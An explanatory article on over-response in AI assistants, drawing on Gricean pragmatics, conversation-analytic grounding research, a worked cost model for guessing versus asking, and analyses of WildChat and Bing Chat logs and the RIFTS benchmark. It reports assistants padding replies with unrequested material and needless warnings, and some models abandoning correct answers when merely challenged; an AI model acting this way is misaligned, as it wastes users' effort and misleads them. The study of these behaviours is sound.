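# Over-response in AI assistants: why models answer more than was asked and seldom ask clarifying questions

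## What over-response is and how it differs from a long answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text, which their developers have trained to answer whatever people type. They often give more than the user asked for. They also seldom put a question to the user before answering, even when the request leaves out something that matters. The name over-response, for a reply that gives too much, comes from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, who labelled 45% of assistant turns in chat logs that way, against 5% for people playing the assistant. (A turn is one party's stretch of talk or text before the other party replies.)

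Suppose a user types only "Write a story." The assistant could write one. It could explain that a story needs a plan, provide the plan, and then add an example story. It could ask whether the user wants only a story or also a plan for writing one. Or it could treat the request as clear and ask whether the story is for a class.

Only the reply with the plan is an over-response. Shaikh and colleagues define one as a turn that includes "more than what another participant reasonably asked for" and also answers follow-up questions nobody has asked yet. The plan answers "how would I write one?", a question this user may never have had. In their version of the example, the user then has to make a repair (correct a misunderstanding after it has happened) by telling the assistant to send just the story. Their scheme places over-response alongside clarification as a way to deal with doubt about what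 the other party wants. An assistant that cannot tell whether the user wants a story or a plan can ask or supply both, so over-responding is sometimes a decision not to ask.

### Quantity and length

The idea behind the definition goes back at least to H. P. Grice (1975), who treated talk as a cooperative activity in *Logic and Conversation* and set out maxims for what cooperating people expect of one another. One maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation calls for at that point. The other is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, rather than two or six. Grice's example for relevance fits assistants even better. A cook who is still mixing ingredients does not expect to be handed an oven cloth, though it may be welcome later. Likewise, the user may want the unrequested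 plan later, but the assistant supplies it now.

Grice was not sure that his list needed a maxim against giving too much information. He wrote that the excess might merely waste time, and that the maxim of relevance might rule it out anyway. But he also thought it could raise side issues and mislead hearers, who assume there must be some point to it. If over-response only wastes time, it is a minor nuisance that users can skim past, so the case for taking it seriously depends on the other two effects.

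Shaikh and colleagues (2025) describe over-response as "flouting" Grice's maxim of quantity, which slightly misuses his term. For Grice, a speaker who flouts a maxim breaks it blatantly, so that the hearer looks for an implied meaning. An assistant that appends a plan isn't hinting at anything, so its reply is closer to what Grice called a quiet violation, which he thought liable to mislead.

Wordiness is a different fault from over-response, and Grice put it under its own heading, manner, with the instruction to be brief. A story that takes three pages to reach the forest is wordy, while a tight story with a plan attached is over-informative. A user who asks for a 2,000-word report and gets 2,000 words has received what they asked for. Somebody who asks whether 17 is prime needs one word, and for most people who would ask, a second sentence explaining what primes are is already too much.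 *Not What, But How* (2026), a framework for auditing model replies, makes the same distinction. It treats length as a description of a reply and quantity as a norm, which a reply meets when it gives adequate information without needless detail or omissions.

Even a very short reply can say too much. In the test items of *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025), one character asks another for a favourite fruit. "Watermelon which is a fruit" counts as a violation and "Watermelon which is juicy" does not, though the first is only one word longer. The items target redundancy, which is narrower than over-response, so the second reply passes even though it also adds information that wasn't asked for.

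Length is also only loosely related to usefulness. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) examined messages in which models instructed another model, the builder, and found only small correlations between message length and the correctness of the result. Short messages tended to fail when they left out something the builder needed. The experiment measured task success, not whether anyone felt overloaded, so it bears on only part of the question. Over-responses are often verbose, as Shaikh and colleagues observe, so a word count is some evidence of over-response, but it cannot settle a particular case.

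### Questions an assistant can ask

A clarifying question settles what the other person meant or gets information the request left out, such as whether the user wants a story or a plan. A follow-up question takes the request as understood and seeks further information about it, such as whether the story is for a class. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both from human conversations. When a student of English says that she leads her class, rather like a president or mayor, the teacher clarifies by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" When someone is sad because friends at work resent a move to a new job, a supporter who already understands the problem follows up by asking, "Are you happy about the new position?"

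A question is probably a clarifying one if it sounds awkward with "Ok" in front of it. Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, trace this test to work by Gabsdil in 2003. A man who hears that there are only two people in the class can reply "Two people?", but "Ok, two people?" is odd because he accepts the statement and then queries it. A lieutenant who hears of an accident can naturally say "Ok. Who is hurt?", which means the question is not a clarifying one.

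The test fails on instructions. In another of their examples, someone receives directions for drawing a line and replies, "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" This sounds natural, even though it checks what the speaker meant. The test fails because "Ok" can mean that the hearer caught the words, found the object in question, or did what he was told. Benotti and Blackburn therefore replace it with a sign that the hearer has finished the task. "Ok, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" no longer works as a check on the instruction.

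The revision matters for requests to assistants. Under the original test, "OK. What should the story be about?" sounds fine, so the question would be a follow-up. Under the revised test, "I have written it. What should it be about?" is absurd, so the question is a clarifying one. The revised result seems better, since the answer has to come before the writing. "Is it for a class?" sounds fine after either opening, so it is a follow-up question under both tests.

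People who label conversations find it hard to tell clarifying questions from follow-ups. In the 2025 study, much of the early disagreement among annotators was about these two kinds of question. Shaikh and colleagues used GPT-4 as a labeller in the 2023 paper. Without examples, it scored only 0.40 on clarifying questions and 0.70 on follow-ups, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. With examples, it scored 0.85 and 0.91. Figures for how often a model asks any question are probably more reliable than figures for each kind.

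Many replies end by offering a new task, such as "Would you like me to turn this into a play?" This kind of question belongs in neither group, since the assistant has already done the work and a yes or no reveals nothing about what "Write a story" meant. Anyone who measures a model's ask rate (the share of requests to which it replies with a question instead of an answer) by counting question marks will include these offers and miss clarification requests phrased as statements. According to Benotti and Blackburn, corpus studies find that statements are the most common form. A closing offer is also milder than over-response, because a user who gets a story and the offer of a plan can decline the plan without having to read it.

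A request can call for a clarifying question because it is ambiguous or because it is underspecified, and annotation guides tend to group the two. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, had annotators look for requests for further information made because an instruction was "underspecified, ambiguous or not clear". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, separate them. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, so it is unclear which problem the user has in mind. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but leaves out something needed to solve it. "Write a story" is ambiguous from a newspaper editor, who may want a news report. It is underspecified no matter who sends it, because it gives no subject, length or intended reader.

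Underspecification is harder to notice than ambiguity. The wording of an ambiguous request supports competing readings, but an underspecified request may give no sign that a fact is missing. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can silently assume a value for the missing fact and answer with confidence. They formally define a problem as underspecified if the known facts leave open at least two situations that would give different answers. Suppose the task is to name an animal and the only clue is that it can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify any of the four, and no smaller set of facts is, so the degree of underspecification is three. If the animal is the shark, the fact about gills is enough.

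This standard works for problems with one right answer. A story has no single right answer, so every creative request would count as underspecified, and no user wants to be questioned about every gap. Someone has to judge which gaps matter. "Write me a resume," an example used by Shaikh and colleagues, is an easy case because no reply can be much good without the person's work history.

### Hard cases

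"Yes" fully answers the literal question "Do you have the time?", but adding "it's six" is not an over-response. *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (Clark, 1979) explains that such a question also conveys a request, and that an expected response must at least deal with the request. "Yes, I can" is therefore not enough for "Can you tell me what time it is?" A remark that deals with neither the literal question nor the request, such as "we'd better hurry", is an added move.

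Clark also had a caller telephone local merchants to find out when they closed. Of 30 asked "Do you close before seven tonight?", 57% said yes or no and gave the closing time, 27% gave only the time, and 13% said only yes or no. More than four in five went beyond the literal question and told her what she wanted to know. A person's request includes the information their words were evidently meant to get.

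A café customer who asks for iced tea when there is none has not asked about alternatives. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) had people write replies in situations like this, and most often they offered the substitute that best suited the asker, such as iced coffee. In a second experiment, the same options appeared in two settings where the asker had different needs, and people changed their suggestions to match. Only 3% of their replies listed everything available. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, listed everything in 42% of its replies when it had no example to follow and in none when it had one worked example. People also answer more than was asked, but they mostly add only what serves the asker's purpose. An answer becomes an over-response when its additions no longer serve that purpose.

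Unrequested safety warnings are harder to classify, but the test is whether the request involves a real risk that the user may not know about. Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach, and the assistant adds that bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas. Most people would want to know that, and a bathroom may well contain both, so the warning should count as "reasonably asked for". A reminder to consult a professional at the end of a pancake recipe should not. It raises Grice's worry about misled hearers, because a reader who assumes that the warning has a point will look for a danger that is not there.

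The definition of over-response is hardest to apply to beginners. A beginner may type a narrow question because a better one has not occurred to them, and a reply that sticks to the wording will fail that person. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, Miyake and Norman (1978) found that novices asked more questions on easy tasks, while experts asked more on hard ones. Designers of computer systems recognized the problem decades ago. Kaplan argued in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* that casual users are often inexpert in the subject itself, so a system should respond to a misconception when it can detect one. Wahlster et al. (1983), in *Over-Answering Yes-No Questions*, made extended answers a design goal, with an explicit trade-off between informativeness and simplicity.

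That trade-off remains. Beginners gain the most from a well-chosen addition but are the least able to tell the answer from the padding. Correcting a mistaken assumption falls within what a beginner reasonably asked for, but adding six more topics in case one helps probably does not. Asking what the beginner is trying to do would often find the right topic sooner.

### Who decides what a user reasonably asked for

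Whether a reply is an over-response should depend on the user's purpose, but researchers who work from logs rarely know it. In the 2025 study, three co-authors labelled 30 conversations (108 messages) by hand, and GPT-4o-mini then labelled the rest. On the 21 over-responses in the hand-labelled set, the model scored 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The users took no part in the labelling, so the labels reflect an outsider's view of what a typical person making that request would want.

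Observers can disagree about the goal behind a question. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), participants named possible goals behind a question about whether an item was available. Aims specific to the situation made up 42% of the replies, getting the item itself 35%, and general information 17%. Some of that spread arose because each participant had to give three goals. Still, a list of alternatives is useful to someone who wanted to know what was available, but surplus to someone who wanted only the item.

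Training an assistant involves the same judgement. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. It can then continue almost any document but does not dependably act as an assistant. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example requests paired with good answers, and it learns to reply in the same manner. Then, in preference optimisation, people, or a model standing in for them, compare replies to the same request, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Often developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score replies, and then use its scores to steer the training. Those who write the example answers or compare the replies therefore decide, in effect, how much the assistant should give in response to "Write a story", and they seldom include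 the person who wanted the story.

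## What a long answer does to a conversation, in theory

Someone asks an assistant, "How do I get my deposit back?" The 400-word reply assumes that the deposit was for a rented flat in England, that the tenancy has ended and that the landlord has refused to pay. It ends with a draft letter to the landlord. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the user has at least wasted time reading, which Grice saw as the lesser problem with excess information. Research on ordinary conversation gives reason to expect a larger problem, because people talking to each other usually settle such assumptions one or two at a time before building on them.

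### Presentation and acceptance

*Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) gives a standard account of how people in a conversation establish common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they both take to be shared. Many theorists had assumed that a remark enters the common ground as soon as somebody makes it. Clark and Schaefer objected that the listener may mishear or misunderstand the remark, and then the two people's beliefs about what they share begin to differ.

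They therefore divided each contribution into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it. The contribution is complete when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Grounding is the process of reaching this shared belief.

In one of their examples, a man asks "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off. The other man says "pardon", hears the question again and answers, "oh, only Friday and Monday". His answer is evidence that he understood the question. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known that something had gone wrong. Continuing to pay attention is weaker evidence of understanding than an answer, while saying "uh huh", paraphrasing, or repeating the words back, as people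 do with telephone numbers, is stronger.

Speakers proceed in small steps. Clark and Schaefer drew on the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of secretly taped British conversations, in which a new turn began after a median of 13 words. When one person spoke for 30 words or more, the listener put in a "yes" or an "m" after a median of only nine. Clark and Schaefer reasoned that stopping after every word would take too long, but stopping too rarely would let misunderstandings grow before anyone could repair them. Speakers take even smaller steps when the material is difficult. In one telephone call, a woman gives an address in six parts and waits for a response to each. When the caller misses the street number and says "sorry", the woman repeats it before giving the street name.

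By that standard, the reply about the deposit is some thirty steps delivered at once. Suppose the user answers, "Can you make the letter firmer?" This is good evidence that the user wanted a letter and has a landlord to send it to, but no evidence about whether the flat is in England. The user may have checked that assumption or skipped the paragraph, and the assistant can't tell which. To respond to every assumption, the user would have to go through the reply and list them, which hardly anyone will do.

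Moving on to something else does not always count as accepting what was just said. In another of Clark and Schaefer's transcripts, a man is describing some young people when his listener asks the name of one of them. He keeps describing the others, and the listener drops the question. Clark and Schaefer conclude that the listener failed to contribute the question, because acceptance requires a relevant next move. If the same holds for chat, the parts of a long answer that the user never takes up do not become common ground, even though they are on the screen. This becomes a problem when the assistant's next reply treats them as agreed.

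### Where the other person can come in

Spoken turns stay short partly because listeners get many chances to end them. *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) sets out the rules, based on recordings of natural conversation. A turn consists of units, each a sentence, clause, phrase or single word, and listeners can tell roughly where a unit will end. At each possible ending, the turn may pass to someone else. If the speaker has chosen who goes next, for instance by asking someone a question, that person has to talk. Otherwise anyone may start, and the first to do so gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue, and the same rules apply at the end of the next unit.

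A speaker is entitled to only one unit at a time. People can tell long stories only because their listeners keep passing up chances to speak. Sacks and colleagues concluded that speaker and listeners determine the length of a turn together. They also found that a listener who hasn't understood gets some priority, and can win the turn by opening with a question about the last remark, even when another person started first.

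In a chat window, the user can reply only after the assistant finishes. The reply about the deposit may contain 25 sentences, and the user can do nothing useful after any of the first 24. Most chat programs have a stop button, but pressing it gives the assistant no information about what was wrong, and the text often appears faster than anyone can read it. So the assistant alone decides how long its turn lasts. It can also end its turn early by asking a question, which under these rules obliges the user to speak next.

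People over-respond too, but in conversation the listener can interrupt. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) includes an exchange during a hurricane in which a civil defence director asks his chief engineer about the weather. The engineer reports squalls, the wind direction, the estimated gusts and the sustained wind speed. He has just reached the "anticipated duration" when the director asks again: is it raining, is it windy, or what? The engineer had been answering a more technical question than the director meant to ask, and the misunderstanding came to light after about forty words. Over chat, the director could not have interrupted and would have received the full report.

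### Why correction comes late

Schegloff studied misunderstandings that survive the first chances to fix them. A speaker can repair a remark while making it or just afterwards. The listener can raise a problem in the next turn, as the man who said "pardon" did. If the listener notices no problem, his response may still reveal a misunderstanding, which the original speaker can then correct. Schegloff calls this correction third position repair, and it often takes the form "No, I don't mean X, I mean Y". Sacks and Schegloff ranked these opportunities by how often people use them in a manuscript from about 1971, and the earliest was the most used.

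A clarifying question from an assistant is a next-turn repair, while a user's correction after the answer, such as "No, I meant the deposit on the van," is a third position repair. An assistant that answers at length without asking leaves any repair to the user, who then has a lot of text to correct.

The longer an answer is, the more there is to undo if it rests on a misunderstanding. At the same civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing them out, saying, "Most of 'em. This, this". He is thinking of the shelters, but she explains that she means the roads. He has said only a few words by then. An assistant with the same wrong idea could have produced a full table of shelters, with addresses and capacities. In one of Clark and Schaefer's transcripts, someone who has asked "who evaluates the property" turns out to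 mean who sets the asking price, and the two speakers abandon the first answer, which was about a surveyor. A single sentence is easy to abandon, but a user who has read 400 words may try to salvage them, and will then need to work out which paragraphs depended on the mistake.

A clarifying question such as "Which deposit?" also lets the person who wrote the request correct it before anything depends on it. This fits a pattern that Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) described in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, where people correct their own words much more often than others correct them. "Preference" here refers to how turns and sequences work, not to what the speakers want.

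The user may also fail to notice the mistake. In Schegloff's data, a teenager who calls a radio show speaks of suburban children who "rob". A page and a half of transcript later, the host mentions a child who robs a store and gets away by car, and the caller explains that he meant things like broken windows at schools. The host had misunderstood the word, or at least understood it differently, all along, but nothing he said had depended on it. An assumption in the middle of a long reply can stay hidden in the same way until the user acts on it. Trouble may also spread. Shaikh and colleagues found in chat logs that a turn spent on correction makes another one more likely.

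Third position is the last point at which people regularly repair a misunderstanding, but Schegloff found a few later repairs, where the listener realises the mistake from a follow-up remark. For example, a visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says. An assistant could in principle catch its own mistakes this way, but Schegloff treated these few cases with caution.

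### What changes in writing

All of these examples come from speech, and we shouldn't expect a chat window to work like a telephone call. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compared media by the effort people need to ground what they say. They listed eleven kinds of effort, which they called "costs". The speaker or writer has to formulate and produce a message, and the other person has to receive and understand it. Both have to deal with the rest, such as delays, changes of speaker, mistakes and repairs. According to their principle of least collaborative effort, people try to minimise the work they do together, so they ground things differently when the effort required changes.

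One of their illustrations is a study by Cohen (1984), in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would first mention a little blue cap, wait for the student to find it, and then explain where to put it. Tutors who typed put all of this in one message. Clark and Brennan explained that typing takes more effort than talking, and that handing over the turn also takes more effort when typing, so people do more in each turn. Brennan similarly observes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people ground larger pieces in email and letters than in speech.

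Long written turns are therefore partly normal, and the 13-word figure is not a target for an assistant. But Clark and Brennan expected more misunderstandings over a keyboard than over the telephone, and expected repairs to take more effort. They derived these predictions from their framework and did not test them.

Assistants also change how much effort each side of a conversation spends, in a way that no medium in 1991 did. A long message takes a person time to write, and that effort limits its length. Clark and Brennan observed that people use fewer words when typing than when talking, and that faster typists are willing to use more. A language model can produce 400 words in seconds, so it has no such limit unless its developers build one in, for instance by penalising length in training. The user still has to read and understand those words at a human pace, and type any correction by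 hand.

### The case for covering several readings

There is nevertheless a respectable argument for the long answer, and it also rests on the medium. Speech fades, but text stays on the screen. Clark and Brennan call this reviewability and discuss it as a way to go back over a message. A reader who can go back can also skip ahead. If the reply about the deposit has one heading for landlords and another for van hire, a user who hired a van can find the right part in a few seconds. (A voice assistant could not defend itself like this.)

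A clarifying question also takes more time and effort in writing than in speech. The user has to read it, type an answer and wait, and may have switched to another window in the meantime. If the request has two plausible readings, a reply that covers both can save an exchange. The part that covers the second reading may also be useful in itself to a user who doesn't know that deposit rules vary by place.

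How well this works depends on whether the user can recognise the part that applies. Somebody who knows that the deposit was for a van can skip the section about landlords, but somebody who doesn't know whether they had a tenancy or a licence to occupy, which can give them different rights, has to read both sections and may still pick the wrong one. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, note that listing several interpretations in one reply can be inefficient. Listing two may well be efficient and listing ten almost certainly isn't, so we need some way to compare the effort of listing interpretations with that of asking a clarifying question.

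### Guessing, covering and asking

In 1999, Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who later co-authored the 2025 study of chat logs, proposed a rule for when software should act on a user's possible goal, ask about it, or wait. The software should estimate how likely it is that the user has that goal, then compare the expected benefit of each option. It should act when the goal is very likely and leave the user alone when it is very unlikely. In between, it should ask, provided the question isn't too disruptive. The thresholds depend on how much harm mistakes and interruptions do. Shaikh and colleagues describe a related system for routing telephone calls, from work by Horvitz and Paek in 2007, which predicted when a conversation was likely to go wrong and transferred the caller to a human operator early.

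An invented example shows how the rule applies to a request with several possible interpretations. Waiting is not an option because the user expects a reply, but the assistant can act by answering either the most likely interpretation or all of them. Suppose reading one answer takes the user 1 unit of effort. A clarifying question takes *q* units, including reading it and typing a response. A repair takes *r* units, plus 1 more to read the second answer. There are *k* possible interpretations, the most likely has probability *p*, and one repair is always enough.

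If the assistant guesses, the user spends 1 unit of effort on the first answer and another *r* + 1 if the guess is wrong. If it covers every reading, the user spends *k*. If it asks, the user spends *q* on the question and 1 on the answer. In the table, *q* is 1 and *r* is 2, since a correction usually takes more work than a reply to a simple question.

| The assistant's choice | Expected cost to the user | Two readings, one with probability 0.9 | Five equally likely readings |
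|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 + (1 − *p*)(*r* + 1) | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Cover every reading | *k* | 2 | 5 |
| Ask first | 1 + *q* | 2 | 2 |

The middle column might describe a user who writes, "I've just moved out. How do I get my deposit back?" The deposit is almost certainly for the flat, though it could be for the removal van. A guess will be wrong one time in ten, and a wrong guess costs an extra 3, so the average cost of guessing is 1.3. Asking which deposit the user means would be a nuisance here, and so would adding a section on vans. Without the user's first sentence, the deposit could also be for a hotel, a car or a wedding venue. If all five readings are equally likely, a guess is wrong four times in five, and asking has by far the lowest average cost.

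Under these assumptions, guessing takes less effort on average than asking whenever the most likely reading has a probability above two-thirds. Covering every reading takes as much effort as asking when there are two readings, and more when there are more than two. But this comparison depends heavily on the assumption that every section takes the same effort to read. If the user can dismiss an irrelevant section with a quarter of the effort, covering five readings takes 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 units, the same as asking. Covering two readings takes 1.25 units, the least of the three options and slightly less than guessing even in the easy case. The argument from skimming is therefore serious for users who can tell at a glance which section they need.

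The argument has less force when the request is clear and the assistant adds something anyway, like the plan attached to the story. Suppose the plan takes one unit of effort to read, and a user who wants it but doesn't get it spends one unit to ask for it and another to read it. Including the plan then saves effort overall only if more than half of users would have asked for it. If users who don't want it can skip it with a quarter of the effort of reading it, the threshold drops to one in five. Many additions would still fail that test. "Waiting", in Horvitz's sense, would mean sending the story and adding the plan only if the user asks.

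### What the example leaves out

The assumption that one repair is enough is optimistic. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave five models maths problems and then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" When GPT-4o had been wrong, it repeated the same wrong answer more than 70% of the time. A DeepSeek model corrected most of its wrong answers to solvable problems, but it also abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct answers when challenged. These are older models, and a user who writes "I meant the van" gives an assistant more information than one who asks "Are you sure?" Still, if each repair had only an even chance of success, the expected effort of guessing among five readings would rise from 3.4 to 5.8.

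The example also assumes that the user notices a wrong answer. Someone who follows the English rules for a flat in Scotland may never ask for a correction, and may lose the deposit. The assistant's estimate of *p* can also be wrong. If it estimates *p* at 90% when five readings are equally likely, it will guess, and its users will spend 3.4 units of effort on average instead of the predicted 1.3.

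When an action is irreversible, asking a question can be worthwhile even if the assistant is nearly certain what the user means. An assistant that manages files may receive the instruction "Delete the old drafts" and be 99% sure which folder the user means. If deleting the wrong folder carries a penalty of 1,000, guessing has an expected penalty of about 11, while the penalty for asking is still 2. The assistant can't cover both readings, because that would mean deleting both folders.

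At the other extreme, some users cannot answer a clarifying question. A beginner may not know which kind of tenancy they have, and someone who set a task running overnight will not see the question until morning. In these cases *q* is very high, or the user's answer would be a guess, so covering two readings of the request may be the best the assistant can do.

The assistant could also guess and say so in the first line, as in "I've assumed this is a rented flat in England." People do something similar in speech. In an example from Clark and Schaefer, a speaker who is unsure of a name says "a man called Annegra?" with a rising tone and a short pause. The listener says, "yeah, Allegra", and the story continues. A user can't correct a written assumption mid-sentence, but stating it shows the user what to check and makes a repair easier to write. If this halved the effort of a repair to 1, guessing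 among five readings would take an effort of 2.6. That is still more than asking would take, but when the assistant can't ask the user, guessing is much better than giving five answers.

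## What logs of deployed assistants show

An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can guess, answer several possible readings of the request, or ask a clarifying question. Logs of real conversations show what assistants do in ordinary use, where nobody has made the requests vague on purpose.

The comparison between 45% over-response for AI assistants and 5% for people playing the assistant is based on three collections of conversations in English. Shaikh and colleagues used 55,344 conversations from WildChat, one per user, which people had agreed to share in return for free use of OpenAI's models. They used another 13,100 from Bing Chat, a Microsoft service that also ran on OpenAI models. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and they had permission to study the service's logs. The remaining 490 conversations came from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays a user with an errand,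 such as finding a restaurant or booking a hotel, and another person plays the assistant.

### Labelling the turns

The labels name grounding acts, which people use to make sure they have understood each other. Some acts, such as an expected reply, an acknowledgment or a follow-up, advance the conversation. Clarifications and over-responses deal with doubt about what someone wants. The remaining acts respond to a failure. They are repairs, reformulations (the same request in other words) and restarts. In a restart, a user opens a new session by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes.

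GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did most of the labelling. Three authors labelled a sample by hand, discussed their disagreements and labelled again, reaching an average kappa of 0.71. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.71 is respectable, but they presumably agreed less before the discussion.

The model's average F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, was 0.75 out of 1 against these hand labels. Its score for over-response was 0.76. It could have got that score by finding 16 of the 21 examples and wrongly adding five, which would leave the total correct, or by finding 19 and wrongly adding ten. If it erred in the second way throughout, the true rate of over-response would be about a third. The hand labels themselves offer some reassurance. Roughly half of the 108 messages must have come from assistants, some of whom were human, so the 21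 over-responses amount to nearly 40% of assistant turns.

Clarifying questions are harder to count because they are rare. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 on only seven examples, which implies at least one false alarm among the other 101 messages. Even a 1% error rate matters when the reported rate of clarification by assistants is only 2%. The label counts for the 108 hand-labelled messages add up to 108, so each message apparently got a single label. A reply that gave too much and then asked a question could count as an over-response or a clarification, but not both.

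### What users and assistants did

The conversations with AI assistants look very different from those between people.

| Share of turns | Users of AI assistants | AI assistants | Users in MultiWOZ | People playing the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-response | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |
| Clarification | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Repair or reformulation | 23% | – | 7% | – |

According to the paper's text, the 23% consists of 18% repairs and 5% reformulations. But the same passage says the restart rate of 10.7% is higher than the repair rate, so the 18% and 5% may be swapped. Either way, users of AI assistants made repairs or reformulations about three times as often as users of human assistants.

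Users left many over-responses uncorrected. Users and assistants take roughly equal numbers of turns, so even if every correction had followed an over-response, about half of the over-responses would have gone uncorrected. We can't tell why from the logs, but some users probably welcomed the extra material or skipped it, and others probably gave up and left.

### Users are not assistants

According to the paper's abstract, models were "three times less likely to initiate clarification" than humans. The humans in this comparison were the assistants' users, who clarified in 6% of turns, while the models did so in 2%. People playing the assistant clarified at the same rate as the models.

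Even so, 2% may still be too low. A hotel booking involves a few details that both parties know to expect, such as the dates and the price range. WildChat users asked for many different kinds of things, so an assistant there may well need to ask questions more often than a booking agent does.

The abstract also compares follow-ups, and users of AI assistants made 15.6 times as many as the assistants did. Part of this gap comes from the roles. The labelling scheme's example of a user's follow-up is "Can you make it longer?", which an assistant writing a story has no reason to ask. But the people in MultiWOZ had the same two roles, and their ratio was only 1.7. Users may send more follow-ups when a task is open-ended, which would explain some of the difference. Still, the follow-up figures are better evidence that AI assistants ask too little than the clarification figures are. The annotators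 had trouble telling follow-ups from clarifying questions, and "Which part of town?" could plausibly be either, so it seems safer to conclude that human assistants asked more questions overall than that they asked more of one kind.

The over-response rates of 45% for AI assistants and 5% for people compare the same role on different tasks. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that in a sample of 1,000 WildChat requests, 62% were for assistance or creative writing and 6% for factual information. Writing a cover letter offers more chances to add tips or a second version than looking up a train does, and a person looking up a train must type every extra word by hand. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that such differences make direct comparison difficult. People would probably over-respond to more than 5% of WildChat's requests, but the actual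 rate is unknown.

WildChat's models are also old. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). Results from tests of newer models are mixed on how much has changed. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), the latest models asked clarifying questions far more often than their predecessors, but in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked them for only about 11% of very vague requests.

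### Corrections that follow corrections

In WildChat, 12% of first user turns repaired or reworded something, and after such a turn, the chance that the user's next turn would do the same was 30%. The corresponding figures in Bing Chat were 8% and 32%. After a turn that advanced the conversation, the chance of another also rose, from 32% to 47% in WildChat and from 23% to 44% in Bing Chat.

Shaikh and colleagues describe failures as compounding, which suggests that one misunderstanding helps to cause the next. That may be so, for the same reasons that a long answer is hard to undo, but the same numbers would appear if some conversations were harder than others. If one conversation in five is difficult, with a 40% chance of a correction at every turn, and the rest have a 5% chance, the overall rate is 12%. After one correction, the chance of another is 28%, because the conversation is probably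 a difficult one, even though no correction has caused the next. Separating the two explanations would require changing the assistant's early replies to comparable requests and seeing what followed.

Users sometimes correct an assistant that understood their request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) sorted the later turns of real conversations and found that 36% were new requests, 31% were follow-ups with feedback and 33% were follow-ups without feedback. One example of feedback is "Use Python instead of Java for the code example". This user may have been correcting a wrong guess, in which case a clarifying question would have helped, or may have changed their mind after seeing the Java code.

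Restarts are also ambiguous. The 10.7% figure covers WildChat users who had more than one session. It includes people who abandoned a conversation that had gone wrong, but it could also include someone who liked the first batch of product names and opened a new window to get another.

### Forecasting trouble from the request

If certain requests reliably lead to trouble, an assistant could ask about them before answering. To find such requests, Shaikh and colleagues trained a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B as a forecaster. After each user message in WildChat conversations, they inserted a marker for the kind of grounding act in the user's next message. Given a new request, the trained model estimates which marker comes next. Its input doesn't include the assistant's reply, so it predicts the user's reaction before the assistant has answered.

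The forecaster's average ROC AUC was 0.61. This means that, given one request whose user went on to correct the assistant and another whose user didn't, it would assign the first a higher probability of correction about 61% of the time. Chance would be 50%. GPT-4o-mini, given a few examples, scored 0.51. The request alone therefore helps only a little in predicting what will go wrong. Either the reply matters a good deal or users are hard to predict, and probably both are true.

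### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then used forecasters of this kind to build RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 WildChat requests. For each type of user reaction, they took requests that a forecaster had classified correctly and kept those with the strongest predictions. The model under test sees only the request and writes one reply. If the forecast is that the user will follow up, the model should ask a follow-up question first. If the forecast is that the user will correct the assistant or seek clarification, it should ask a clarifying question. Otherwise, it should ask neither kind of question.

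Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% according to the paper, though their results by category work out nearer 25%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. Of the 578 requests in the test set, 139 need no question, so a model that never asked one would score 24%. The overall scores therefore add little to the finding that these models almost never asked questions. A model that answered every request with a clarifying question would score 50%, because half of the requests need one.

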